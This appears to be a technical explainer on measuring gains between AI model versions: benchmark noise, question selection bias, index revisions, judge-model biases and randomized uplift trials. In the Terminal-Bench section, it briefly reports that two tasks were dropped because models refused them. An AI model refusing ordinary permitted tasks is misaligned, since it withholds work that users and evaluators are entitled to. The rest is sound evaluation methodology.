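- θ is the model's ability.
- b is the question's difficulty, meaning the ability at which the chance of success is one half.
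- a is the question's discrimination, or how steeply the chance of success rises around that point.

The information a question provides about a model's ability is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the question's discrimination and P is the probability that the model solves it. The number of questions a test needs is inversely proportional to this value. With equal discrimination, a question that the models solve 95% of the time provides about a fifth as much information as one they solve half the time, and a question they solve 99% of the time provides about a twenty-fifth as much. Doubling the discrimination quadruples the information.

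The same increase in ability raises a score by more points near 50% than elsewhere. An improvement that raises a score from 50% to 55% would raise a score of 95% only to about 95.9%. As noted earlier, a 1-point gain is hardest to confirm near 50%, where the variance is greatest, but the larger gain there more than makes up for the larger variance.

Estimates of difficulty and discrimination are rough when they come from only a handful of models. A simpler check is to correlate models' success on one question with their score on all the others. If the correlation is close to zero, the question probably measures something different from the rest of the test. If it is negative, better models do worse on the question, and a wrong answer key is a likely reason.

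The same idea works for whole benchmarks. According to Globaia, which publishes a chart of AI progress, the Epoch Capabilities Index also estimates each benchmark's difficulty, using results from models tested on several benchmarks.

### Measuring signal and noise

Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested a cruder measure that needs no model of individual questions. They wanted to know which benchmarks help a developer choose training data by experimenting on small, cheap models. They took models of 60 million to 750 million parameters, trained on 25 different collections of text, and checked how often a benchmark ranked two of them in the same order as it ranked the 1-billion-parameter models trained on the same texts.

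For each benchmark, they calculated:

signal-to-noise ratio = (spread of scores between models / average score) / (standard deviation between checkpoints / average score)

The spread is the highest score minus the lowest among models of similar size. The standard deviation measures how much scores vary across the last few checkpoints of a training run. HellaSwag scores hardly changed between checkpoints, but they also differed little between models. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, varied more both between models and between checkpoints.

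The ratio of signal to noise predicted how often the small models gave the right ranking, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, but neither signal nor noise predicted it alone.

The researchers then used the ratio to select parts of benchmarks. They ranked the subjects of MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and added them one at a time, starting with the highest ratio. A subset of 16 subjects had a higher ratio than the full test and made the rankings 2.6% more accurate. With AutoBencher, a machine-written test, a subset of six subjects improved accuracy by 5%. A larger test is not always better, because the extra questions can add more noise than signal.

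Heineman and colleagues also suggest that a low ratio can be a sign of faulty questions. An earlier check had found errors in at least 5% of the questions in 20 of MMLU's 57 subjects. Ten of those 20 were also among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios, but about seven would be expected there by chance. This is weak evidence, so a low ratio is at most a reason to inspect a subject.

Changing the scoring rule sometimes helped much more than selecting questions. The researchers measured how much probability a model gave to the correct answer, instead of marking its answers right or wrong. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, this raised the ratio from 2.0 to 41.8 and the share of correct rankings from 68% to 95%. The benefit was largest for small models that could hardly solve the tasks. Developers of commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so outsiders may not be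 able to use the method.

A developer with a line of versions could adapt the ratio by dividing the spread between past versions by the standard deviation between repeated runs. This would help rank benchmarks but would not replace a power calculation. Heineman and colleagues measure noise on a fixed set of questions, so their ratio leaves out data noise.

### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 changed its tasks

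For version 4.0 of the command-line test Terminal-Bench, released in August 2026, its maintainers went through the tasks of version 3.0 and removed eight of the 74:

- Two were saturated, which they defined as every model in the latest generation solving the task five times out of five.
- Two triggered refusals, so they measured a model's caution more than its skill.
- Two had solutions that were publicly available.
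- Two had unresolved problems with quality or with the computing platform.

They also repaired instructions, environments or scoring programs in 19 other tasks (Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* counts 20). Finally, following Anthropic's work on infrastructure noise, they ran the tasks with ample computing resources to find limits that no longer affected the scores. Every task now has an 8-hour time limit, which the leading models rarely reach.

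These changes had a large effect on some models' scores. In Snorkel AI's listings, Claude Opus 5 scores 42.7% on version 3.0 and 53.9% on version 4.0. Claude Fable 5 rises from 34.1% to 44.5%, but GPT-5.6 Sol rises only from 34.6% to 37.3%. Sol is half a point ahead of Fable 5 on version 3.0 but 7 points behind on version 4.0.

Removing the eight tasks accounts for little of Opus 5's 11-point increase. Opus 5 must have solved the two saturated tasks, so even if it had failed the other six, removing all eight would have raised its score by only about 2 points. The rest of the increase must come from the repairs, the new limits, different settings or chance.

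A developer who compared a new model's score on version 4.0 with its predecessor's on version 3.0 could therefore find a large gain that doesn't exist. Terminal-Bench now uses its version numbers to prevent this. A change in the first number means old models have to run again. A change in the second means only the scoring has changed, so regrading stored results is enough. After a change in the third, old scores remain valid.

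### What 66 tasks can detect

A test with very few tasks can't reliably detect small gains, even if the tasks are good. For two models that score around 60%, Wang's rule gives a variance of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. With 66 tasks and one run per task, the standard error of the difference is √(0.24 / 66), or about 6 points, and the minimum detectable effect is about 17 points.

Repeated runs lower both. If a fifth of the variance is data noise, as in the running example, the 66 tasks give:

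| Runs per task | Standard error of the difference | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 points | 17 points |
| 3 | 4.1 points | 12 points |
| 5 | 3.6 points | 10 points |
| Unlimited | 2.7 points | 8 points |

So the benchmark can detect a large improvement between generations, but not a 2-point gain, no matter how many times the models run each task. With five runs per task, detecting a gain that small would take about 1,700 tasks.

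Artificial Analysis runs each task three times. In its tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.1% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 39.9%, a difference of more than four standard errors. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 52.0%, and Astra's 7.1-point lead over it is about 1.7 standard errors, which isn't statistically significant.

On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Astra leads Fable 5.1 by only 0.3 points, 58.2% to 57.9%. These scores are consistent with five attempts at each of the 66 tasks, which would mean the models differ by one attempt out of 330. Each model ran in its own developer's software on the leaderboard, while Artificial Analysis ran both in one simple agent program. That may explain why the two gaps differ, but prediction noise alone would typically make them differ by about 4 points.

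Snorkel AI prints a margin beside each score, such as ±2.8 points for Astra. This margin reflects only the variation between runs, not the additional uncertainty about how the models would do on other tasks of this kind.

### The trap of keeping only what the old model failed

Collecting hard questions by keeping only those the predecessor gets wrong can produce a large apparent gain even when the new model is no better.

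Suppose two identical models each have a 50% chance of solving any given question in a set of 500. The old model fails about 250, and the developer keeps only those, so the old model scores 0% on the filtered set. The new model solves about 125 of the 250, or 50%. In a significance test, this 50-point gain would count as overwhelming evidence of improvement, because the new model did better on all 125 questions where the two models' results differ.

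The bias is smaller when most questions are clearly easy or hard for a model, but it doesn't disappear. In the running example, the old model got 100 questions wrong, and the new one solved 44 of them. With the prediction variance assumed earlier, the old model would solve about 30 of the 100 on a second try. Most of the apparent 44-point gain therefore comes from the old model's bad luck on its first run.

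Running the old model again on the filtered questions removes this bad luck, but the set may still be unfair to the old model because it was selected using only that model's failures. Suppose each model solves half of the original questions and gets the same ones right on every run, and that which questions one model solves is unrelated to which the other solves. The old model will then fail every filtered question again, while the new model will solve about half of them, even though the models are equally good.

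It is safer to use several *other* models to select the questions, preferably from different developers, and then run both the old and the new model afresh on the questions that remain. Artificial Analysis did something similar with CritPt, a set of 70 physics problems. It removed the 30 that seven frontier models had all solved in all five attempts and kept the other 40. Because removing a problem took 35 successes, luck affected the selection much less than it would if questions were chosen because one model failed them once.

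Luck still affects which problems are kept. If each of the seven models has a 98% chance of solving a problem, at least one of the 35 attempts will fail about half the time, and the problem will be kept. The recorded attempts on such problems would average about 96%, so a new model with the same 98% chance would seem 2 points better. Rerunning the older models on the kept problems prevents this.

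Checking for faulty questions can introduce the same bias. A developer who checks only the questions that the new model got wrong will discard only questions that count against it. In the running example, the old model won 34 of the 78 disagreements. Discarding seven of those 34 would turn the new model's insignificant lead into a significant one. Reviewers should check all 78 without knowing which model won each one.

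### Three versions of one ranking

Changes to a set of tests can alter the gap between two models even when nobody intends to favour either. Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index twice in September 2026, just as OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber recorded the scores of Astra and Fable 5.1 on all three versions:

| Index version | Main changes | Fable 5.1 | Astra | Fable 5.1's lead |
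|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | – | 66 | 61 | 5 |
| 4.2 | Two tests of office work and long documents added, GPQA Diamond removed | 57 | 55 | 2 |
| 4.3 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 and a new automation test replaced older tests | 53 | 53 | 0 |

Neither model changed. Both scores fell because the tests became harder, and Fable 5.1's fell further.

The same revisions affected Astra's gain over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even more. On the first version, the two models had "similar performance", according to Artificial Analysis' account as reprinted by OODA Loop. The gain was 4 points on version 4.2 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 6 points on version 4.3 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A reader could conclude from the first result that the update was hardly worth having and from the last that it was a clear improvement.

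Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes. It considered GPQA Diamond, a science test, saturated. It corrected errors in the answer keys of another test and stopped counting slow but correct programs as failures in a third. It also raised the weight of tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for developers to train on, from 20% to 45%. It had planned these changes for a later version but brought them forward because the leading models were improving quickly.

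Even so, it published them days after scoring Astra, when it could already see which model each change would help. It could have avoided that doubt by announcing the changes before a release, or by reporting new models' scores on both versions for a while.

The tie on version 4.3 also depends on choices that have little to do with either model's ability. Terminal-Bench 4.0 makes up 10% of the index, so Astra's 7.1-point lead on it raises Astra's total by about 0.7 points relative to Fable 5.1's. If the lead had been 0.3 points, as on the leaderboard, it would have added only about 0.03 points.

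Smaller revisions also matter when the gain is small. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced the models that grade several of its tests. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2's score rose by 2.7 points, more than the gain in the running example.

Each of the three gaps between Astra and Fable 5.1 applies to a different mix of tasks, so none of them is the correct one. A developer comparing two model versions needs scores for both from the same version of the index, and these aren't always available. Globaia switched its chart from the Artificial Analysis index to Epoch's in November 2026 because Artificial Analysis had re-scored only the newest models for version 5.

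## Comparing answers side by side

Many requests to AI models, such as those for summaries, letters or advice, have no single right answer, so developers have a judge read two models' answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The judge can be a person, but developers often use another AI model because it is much cheaper. A judge can also score each answer separately, though Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn that such scores may be worse at telling two models apart.

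### Win rates and ties

The usual summary of these verdicts is the win rate:

win rate = (wins + half of the ties) / number of prompts

Suppose the 500 questions in the running example are open-ended prompts. The judge prefers the new model's answer on 160 of them and the old model's on 150, and calls the other 190 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, the new model's win rate is 255/500, or 51%.

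The win rate doesn't show the number of ties, which affects how strong the evidence is. The earlier paired test's split of 44 to 34, with 422 ties, would also give a win rate of 51%, but its lead of ten is 1.13 standard errors instead of 0.57. Without the ties, the two win rates would be 56% and 52%. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately is clearest.

### Anchors and the Bradley-Terry model

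A head-to-head comparison sets two models' answers against each other. This is easy with two models, but 22 models form 231 pairs. Many leaderboards therefore choose one model as an anchor and compare every other model with it, which takes 21 comparisons per prompt.

The Bradley-Terry model turns the results into a ranking. It gives each model a strength, s, and assumes that:

P(i beats j) = e^sᵢ / (e^sᵢ + e^sⱼ)

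A program then finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. If model A beats the anchor 60% of the time and model B beats it 55% of the time, A's strength is 0.41 above the anchor's and B's is 0.20 above it. The formula predicts that A would beat B about 55% of the time, even though no judge has compared them. This works only if one number per model is enough to predict every match-up.

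### Why the top model is a poor anchor

Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much the choice of anchor matters. They used 22 models and the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a set of difficult user requests and creative writing tasks. Five AI judges compared every pair of models on every prompt, making about 866,000 comparisons in total. The researchers then used each model in turn as the anchor and checked how well each resulting ranking matched the ranking based on all pairs.

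Rankings were most accurate when the anchor was a model of middling strength, and least accurate when it was one of the strongest or weakest. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order when Gemma 3 27B was the anchor, compared with 21 when the anchor was OpenAI's o3, the strongest model. o3 was the worst anchor with all five judges.

The researchers also compared the rankings with votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. They used Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With GPT-OSS 20B as the judge, the correlation was about 0.5 with the best anchor and 0.2 with o3. For every judge, the difference between the best and worst anchors was at least as large as the difference between the best and worst judges.

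o3 is a poor anchor because it wins too often. It beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts reveal nothing about which of the losers is better. A prompt is informative about two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. With o3 as the anchor, this happened 45% of the time on average, compared with 61% for o3 Mini, the most informative anchor.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts a test needs for 80% power at the 5% significance level:

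| Better model's win rate in informative comparisons | Informative comparisons needed | Prompts needed at 61% informative | Prompts needed at 45% informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |

Even with the best anchor, 750 prompts are too few to detect a 55% win rate reliably. The table assumes a one-sided test. A two-sided test needs 783 informative comparisons, or about 1,280 and 1,740 prompts. With an average anchor, using the size of each win as well as its direction reduced the number of prompts needed for a one-sided test from 1,143 to 930.

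### When to compare with the strongest model anyway

A developer who claims a new state of the art still has to compare the new model with the strongest existing system. Every verdict from a comparison with o3, including a loss, helps show whether the new model beats o3. Losses to o3 are useless only when o3 is the baseline for comparing two weaker models.

An anchor is also an inefficient way to compare two versions of a model. Suppose the new version would beat the old one in 55% of head-to-head comparisons. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the verdicts are independent and there are no ties, a two-sided test with 80% power needs:

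| Comparison | Expected win rates | Prompts | Judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head-to-head | 55% for the new version | about 780 | about 780 |
| Anchor as strong as the old version | 50% old, 55% new | about 1,560 | about 3,120 |
| Anchor that beats the old version 90% of the time | 10% old, 12% new | about 4,000 | about 8,000 |

The strong anchor shrinks a 5-point difference to about 2 points, because both versions lose most of the time.

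Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend deciding in this order:

1. If there is a natural baseline, compare the other models directly with it, and draw no conclusions about how those models compare with each other.
2. If there is no natural baseline and there are no more than three models, compare every pair. For three models, this takes no more judgments than an outside anchor would.
3. If there are four or more models but only some of the comparisons matter, run those and report their win rates.
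4. If a full ranking is necessary, choose a middling anchor, test it on a small sample of prompts first, and report how often its comparisons were informative.

The sample can be as small as ten prompts. With that many prompts and at least three models, the estimated informativeness of the 22 possible anchors had a correlation above 0.86 with the values from the full test.

A "middling" anchor performs near the middle of the models being compared. If those models are all close to the frontier, the anchor has to be too. If a leaderboard keeps the same anchor for years, it will gradually become less useful for distinguishing the best models, because newer models will beat the anchor on almost every prompt.

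### Circular preferences

Ranking models through an anchor assumes that preferences are transitive, so that a judge who prefers A to the anchor and the anchor to B also prefers A to B. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 models on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 prompts. When GPT-4 Turbo judged three models, its preferences were non-transitive on about 4% of prompts if the models clearly differed in quality and 8.5% if they were similar. The preferences of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker judge, were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of prompts in both cases.

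Over many prompts, most of these contradictions cancelled out. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and each pair shown in both orders, there were no three models where overall the first beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. But the win rates didn't always fit the Bradley-Terry formula. GPT-4 Turbo's own answers tied with GPT-4o's at 50%, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time. Under the formula, GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the direct comparison gave 72%.

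This single discrepancy could be due to chance, since one at least this large would occur about one time in seven if the verdicts were independent. But if it is real, adding prompts won't remove it, and an error of 4 points is more than enough to hide a small gain or make one appear where there is none. The choice of anchor also affected the rankings, and only 20% of the models kept the same rank under all 20 anchors. Some of those changes in rank must be noise among models of nearly equal strength.

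The simplest way to avoid the problem is to compare the two versions directly. For a full ranking, Xu and colleagues recommend a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate their strengths. This raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 95.0% to 96.4%, a modest improvement that required many more comparisons. They also describe a tournament with fewer comparisons, which matches each new model with opponents near its estimated strength. A leaderboard of 20 models would need about five opponents per new model instead of 19.

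Not all of these contradictions are irrational. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) found no complete circles with any of six small AI judges. Most often, the judge called A and B a tie and B and C a tie but preferred A to C. We would expect this if differences too small for the judge to notice add up. A judge may therefore rate each new version as tied with the one before it, even though the last is clearly better than the first.

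### Order, length and family

When two answers are similar in quality, a judge's other preferences can decide the result. Judges often favor an answer because of its position. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four open-weights families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) judge answers to 194 prompts. Swapping the two answers changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Random guessing would change it in only half, so the order must have influenced the verdicts. The judges chose the first answer 78% of the time. With these judges, a new model that was no better than the old one would win about 78% of comparisons if its answer were always shown first.

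The usual correction is to show each pair in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties. This removes the advantage an answer gets from its position but also discards some real preferences. If 55.4% of the pairs become ties and the judge prefers the new model in 60% of the rest, the win rate is only 54.5%, counting each tie as half a win. At that tie rate, getting 783 decided comparisons would take about 1,760 prompts.

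Choosing the order at random takes half as many judgments as using both orders but leaves more noise in each verdict. Xu and colleagues found that using both orders reduced non-transitive preferences by 17% to 44% for GPT-4 Turbo but slightly increased them for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but more often non-transitive, and letting it declare ties made it both more sensitive to order and more often non-transitive.

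A correction for order effects calculated on one task may be wrong for another. In Brocai and Becker's tests, when the order of the texts changed GPT-5.4-mini's verdict, the model chose the first text 97% of the time on school reading passages but only 3% on student essays.

Answer length also often influences judges. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, compared twelve judges with human annotators. On most criteria, most of the judges favoured the longer answer more often than the humans did. Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge*, noticed that GPT-4o tended to prefer code with a detailed explanation, even if the code was worse, so they told it to judge correctness rather than style.

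This preference can make a newer model look worse than its predecessor. In *Language Model Council* (Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2024), 20 models gave advice about personal conflicts and judged one another's answers. The prompt suggested a limit of 250 words. Gemini 1.0 Pro averaged 228 words and came fourth, while its successor, Gemini 1.5 Pro, averaged 115 and came last. The shorter answers may really have been less helpful, but a developer who looked only at the ranking could mistake a change in length for a large loss of ability.

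A statistical adjustment can estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. In Xu and colleagues' data, this raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 81.4% to 95.0%, a much larger improvement than the tournament's. But they used a style-adjusted version of the Arena ranking, which probably accounts for some of the improvement. The adjustment can also remove a real gain if the new model's answers are longer because they include something useful that the old model's answers left out. A developer should therefore report the win rate both with and without the adjustment.

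Judges also tend to favour models from their own family. This bias is hard to measure because a judge from a strong family has good reason to prefer that family's answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same and changed the judge. Each family received 3.4 to 8.4 points more support from its own judge than from the other three. The average difference, 6.7 points, is larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of one AlpacaEval ranking. A simpler calculation, which compared how each judge treated the different families, had made the Qwen judge look strongly biased and the Yi judge almost unbiased, mainly because Qwen's answers were better.

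Familiarity may partly explain the preference. Judges could predict text from their own model family more easily, and accounting for this reduced the measured effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not claim that familiarity causes the preference.

Newer models also favor their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, even though the models' names were hidden. Revealing the names reduced the effect by only about 0.09 places. The preference also remained when the judges had no list of criteria.

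Judge models don't always favour their own family, however. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge and a Llama judge slightly favoured their own families, but a Qwen judge was 2.78 points harsher on its own. A developer therefore can't correct for family preference by subtracting a standard amount.

In a comparison of successive versions, a judge from the same family may favour both, so its bias may partly cancel out. The bias won't cancel out if the baseline is a competitor's model. The predecessor is a poor judge because it will probably favour its own answers. A judge that adds 5 points to one side's win rate would make two equally good models appear to split 55 to 45, and a test designed to detect that split would give a significant result four times out of five.

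The choice of anchor may also bias a ranking towards models from the anchor's family. Zhao and colleagues used Qwen1.5-32B as the anchor, and the larger Qwen1.5-110B came first, ahead of GPT-4o, although it ranked only 20th on Chatbot Arena. They suggest that using a model as the anchor may raise the rank of its successors, but one surprising result can't establish this.

It is safest to use several judges from model families unrelated to either model, and to choose them before seeing any verdicts. In Awuni and colleagues' study, changing which families were on the panel changed 18.5% of the pairwise results, so a developer who chose the panel after seeing the verdicts could influence which model wins.

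### How consistent judges are on close pairs

Brocai and Becker argue that researchers worry too much about inconsistent judges. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that the stronger answer wins are e raised to the gap in strength. If the gap is 0.2, the stronger answer is only 1.2 times as likely to win as the weaker one, so the verdict will often change. If the gap is 3, the stronger answer is 20 times as likely to win, and a changed verdict is a clear sign of error.

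They tested this on texts that people had already rated, so that the true gaps were roughly known. For 200 school reading passages, these are the shares of verdicts that stayed the same when the order changed:

| Judge | Closest quarter of pairs | Most distant quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 73% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 57% | 96% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 46% |

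A judge's consistency on distant pairs correlated strongly (0.90) with how well its overall ranking matched the human one, but its consistency on close pairs correlated only weakly (0.25). Even Gemma-3-4B, which changed its verdict on most pairs, ranked the passages about as accurately as the far more consistent GPT-5.4-nano. These results come from small judges and educational texts, so they may not apply to stronger judges or to answers written by AI models.

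This is reassuring for someone ranking a wide range of models, but much less so for someone comparing a model with its successor. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that close pairs matter more when the models are similar. A judge can have an excellent record on leaderboards because it gets the easy pairs right, and still be almost useless for detecting a small gain. Before relying on a judge, a developer should test it on pairs about as close as the ones it will decide.

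### Measuring how different the answers are

Two versions may be close in average quality but still give very different answers to individual prompts. Ghosh, Srinivasan and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Compare without Despair*, propose a measure of this called separability, which a developer can calculate before collecting any verdicts. Each model answers a prompt several times, five in their main experiments, and a program scores how similar the answers are:

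separability = the larger of the two models' self-similarities − similarity between the two models' answers

Self-similarity is the average similarity among one model's own answers. If one model's self-similarity is 0.9, the other's is 0.8, and the similarity between their answers is 0.5, the separability is 0.4. Separability is low if the two models write nearly the same thing, or if each model's answers vary so much that neither has a recognisable style.

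In their human study, raters compared five pairs of summaries of the same news article, each pair freshly sampled from the same two models. They picked the same model only 46% of the time. When separability was below 0.2, most sets of ratings were inconsistent, meaning the rater preferred each model at least once. When it was around 0.4, fewer than half were inconsistent. AI judges showed a similar pattern.

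Separability shows where a single verdict is likely to depend on which answers happened to be sampled, but not which model is better. If most prompts have low separability, the developer should expect many ties and plan a larger test. Because human raters' time is expensive, it can also help to send them more of the high-separability prompts. Ghosh and colleagues warn against deleting the rest, which can still contain valuable information. Deleting them would also exaggerate the gain users see, just as removing easy questions does.

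Other researchers use the same word for a property of a whole benchmark, the share of model pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap. On ten leading models, Raju and colleagues report 84% for their own benchmark, 80% for Arena-Hard v0.1 and 73% for AlpacaEval 2.0. This share depends on which models are compared, so a benchmark that separates ten assorted models may not separate two successive versions.

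Counting each judge's vote separately can also raise the share misleadingly. In Zhao and colleagues' study, the share was 90.5% when the votes of all 20 judges counted separately, but 73.7% when a majority vote decided each comparison, which was no better than the best single judge. The judges all read the same answers, so treating their votes as separate evidence probably made the confidence intervals too narrow.

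### When human raters are needed

AI judges can agree with one another but disagree with people. Even when Don-Yehiya and colleagues compared every pair of models, the judges' rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.33 to 0.51 with Chatbot Arena's human ranking. Changing the anchor or adding prompts will not reliably close that gap.

Human raters are most useful when the result depends on a known bias, for example when the new model's answers are much longer or when the win rate changes with the judge's model family. As *PRIMEAPE* did, a developer can have people and the AI judge assess the same sample of answers and check whether the judge favours one side more often than the human raters do. The sample should be random, because a sample of only the surprising verdicts would make the judge look worse than it is.

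This check needs a fairly large sample to be useful for small gains. With 200 pairs and no ties, the standard error of the human win rate is about 3.5 points, so the sample could reveal a large bias but not one of 2 points.

Cost depends mainly on who the raters are. Ghosh and colleagues paid crowdworkers $1.20 for five pairs of summaries, or $240 per 1,000 pairs. At that price, a developer could have people judge the whole test. Medical or legal answers need expert raters, because a confident but wrong answer can persuade a layperson, and experts are far more expensive.

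People are noisy judges too. Awuni and colleagues hired three graduate-level language researchers to label 400 pairs, then excluded one under quality rules set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs. On those pairs, the panel of AI judges gave the same label as the researchers 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common label.

Human preference may also be the wrong thing to measure. Brocai and Becker point out that asking teachers how easy a text is to understand is not the same as testing whether students understand it. Similarly, users may prefer the new model's advice without making better decisions because of it.

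## Running trials with human users

An uplift trial directly measures uplift, the improvement in people's performance that access to an AI system causes relative to a stated control group. Researchers randomly assign people to different tools, give them all the same task and compare the groups' results.

People often report uplift without describing the control group, but a claim that a model gives "35 points of uplift" means little unless we know what the control group could use. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term because the word doesn't specify the study's design, the quantity being estimated, or the direction of the effect.

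### What the control group decides

| Control group | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| No AI and no internet | Everything the model offers, including facts that a web search would have found |
| Internet only | What the model adds to a web search |
| Predecessor | What this release adds for people who had the last one |
| Best AI tools people already have | What this release adds to what is available |

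Suppose 20% of people complete a task unaided, 30% with a search engine and 55% with the new model. The same model then has an uplift of 35 percentage points over the first group and 25 over the second.

Trials of dangerous abilities usually give the control group internet access, because a malicious person would have it too. Blocking AI while leaving the rest of the internet open takes some work, since search engines now show AI summaries above their results. Paskov and colleagues found that what control groups get varies widely between trials, from only basic search to human experts or other software.

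For an everyday product, existing AI tools are often a fairer baseline. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial in Google's health app that compared two specially designed assistants with a plain chatbot, so it measured what the design adds. The researchers pooled the two assistants' results because they were similar, and gave separate figures in an appendix. Pooling is reasonable for a comparison with the chatbot, but a developer choosing between the two assistants would need the separate figures.

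### A three-group trial, step by step

In the earlier example of a difficult task, 20% of people succeed without AI, 50% with the old model and 55% with the new one. A developer can measure all three rates in one trial.

The first step is to assign people to the groups at random. The groups don't have to be the same size. Detecting the 5-point gain takes about 1,560 people with each model, but a no-AI group of 100 is enough to measure the 35-point difference to within about 8 points. Someone outside the team should make the draw. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), an independent statistician used a public source of random numbers at times registered in advance, so nobody could repeat the draw until the groups looked favourable.

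Next, all participants get the same training. Hong and colleagues gave everyone, including the future control group, four hours of instruction in using language models before assigning them to groups. The instruction did not favour any company's product. When a trial compares two versions of a model, participants may have already used the old one for months, which gives it an advantage that training won't remove. The developer can record participants' experience beforehand and use it to balance the groups.

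The developer then fixes the task and the main outcome in writing. The task has to be hard enough to leave room for improvement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends a task that hardly anyone in the control group can finish. That suits a trial whose control group has no AI, but a trial comparing two versions needs a task that is still hard for people using the old model. The paper also recommends dividing the task into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one, so that the later segments still produce data.

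Graders should not know which group produced the results they assess. In Hong and colleagues' trial, two coordinators who did no grading collected the samples, and staff mixed the samples from both groups before assessing them. After the trial, the researchers relaxed one success threshold because it had been unrealistic. They still didn't know who was in which group, so they couldn't choose the change to favour either.

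Participants in a no-AI group always know they have no AI, and their expectations can affect how hard they try. Researchers comparing two versions can avoid much of this problem by putting both models behind the same interface without naming them. Some participants may still recognise a model by its style, so it helps to ask everyone at the end which model they think they had.

The last step is to check whether people used only the tools they were given. Paskov and colleagues distinguish contamination, in which control participants use a forbidden AI tool, from spillover, in which AI users pass on what they have learned. Their interviewees suggested several precautions:

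- lending participants restricted laptops and blocking AI sites on the network
- keeping the groups apart, or scheduling them at different times
- monitoring what the control group uses
- offering an amnesty afterwards, so that people can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay

Rewards for success make participants try harder, as a real user would, but also give the control group a reason to cheat.

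Contamination matters most when the gain is small. If a fifth of the old-model group secretly uses the new model, the expected difference shrinks from 5 points to 4, and the trial needs about 2,440 people per group instead of 1,560. Running the trial before release helps because the old-model group can't get the new model elsewhere, though they may still use a competitor's model.

People who cheat or drop out should stay in their assigned groups for the main analysis. Excluding them can leave groups that differ in more than their tools, because the people who give up on a frustrating task may be the least able.

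### What each pair of groups shows

| Pair | Difference in the example | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| New model against old model | 5 points | The gain from this release |
| Old model against no AI | 30 points | The uplift people could already get |
| New model against no AI | 35 points | The total uplift with the new model |

The no-AI group doesn't make the 5-point estimate more precise, but it helps to interpret a null result, in which the groups using the old and new models do equally well. If both do much better than the no-AI group, AI clearly helps with this task and the new version helps about as much as the old. If all three groups do equally well, it may be that no model could have helped with the task, and the trial provides little evidence about the release.

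A fourth condition, in which the new model attempts the task alone, needs no participants if the task is on a computer. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues recommend it in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) because people with AI may just copy the model's answer, in which case their success reflects the model's ability more than their use of it.

Few trials are large enough to detect small gains between versions. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A trial with 110 participants split into two equal groups can reliably detect only differences of about 27 percentage points or more when success rates are near 50%.

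For harmless tasks, a staged release is a cheaper way to get a large sample. One interviewee pointed out that companies often can't give a new product to everyone at once anyway. If the developer randomly chooses which users get the new version first, those still using the predecessor form a control group, and a popular product could supply 3,000 users in minutes. Developers can't do this with dangerous tasks, so those need a separate trial.

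### Why last year's trial is a poor baseline

Testing only the new model and taking the old model's result from an earlier trial can overstate the gain, because people's skill with AI may have grown in the meantime. An expert at an AI company told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice might get little from a model but succeed with the same model after six months of learning about AI.

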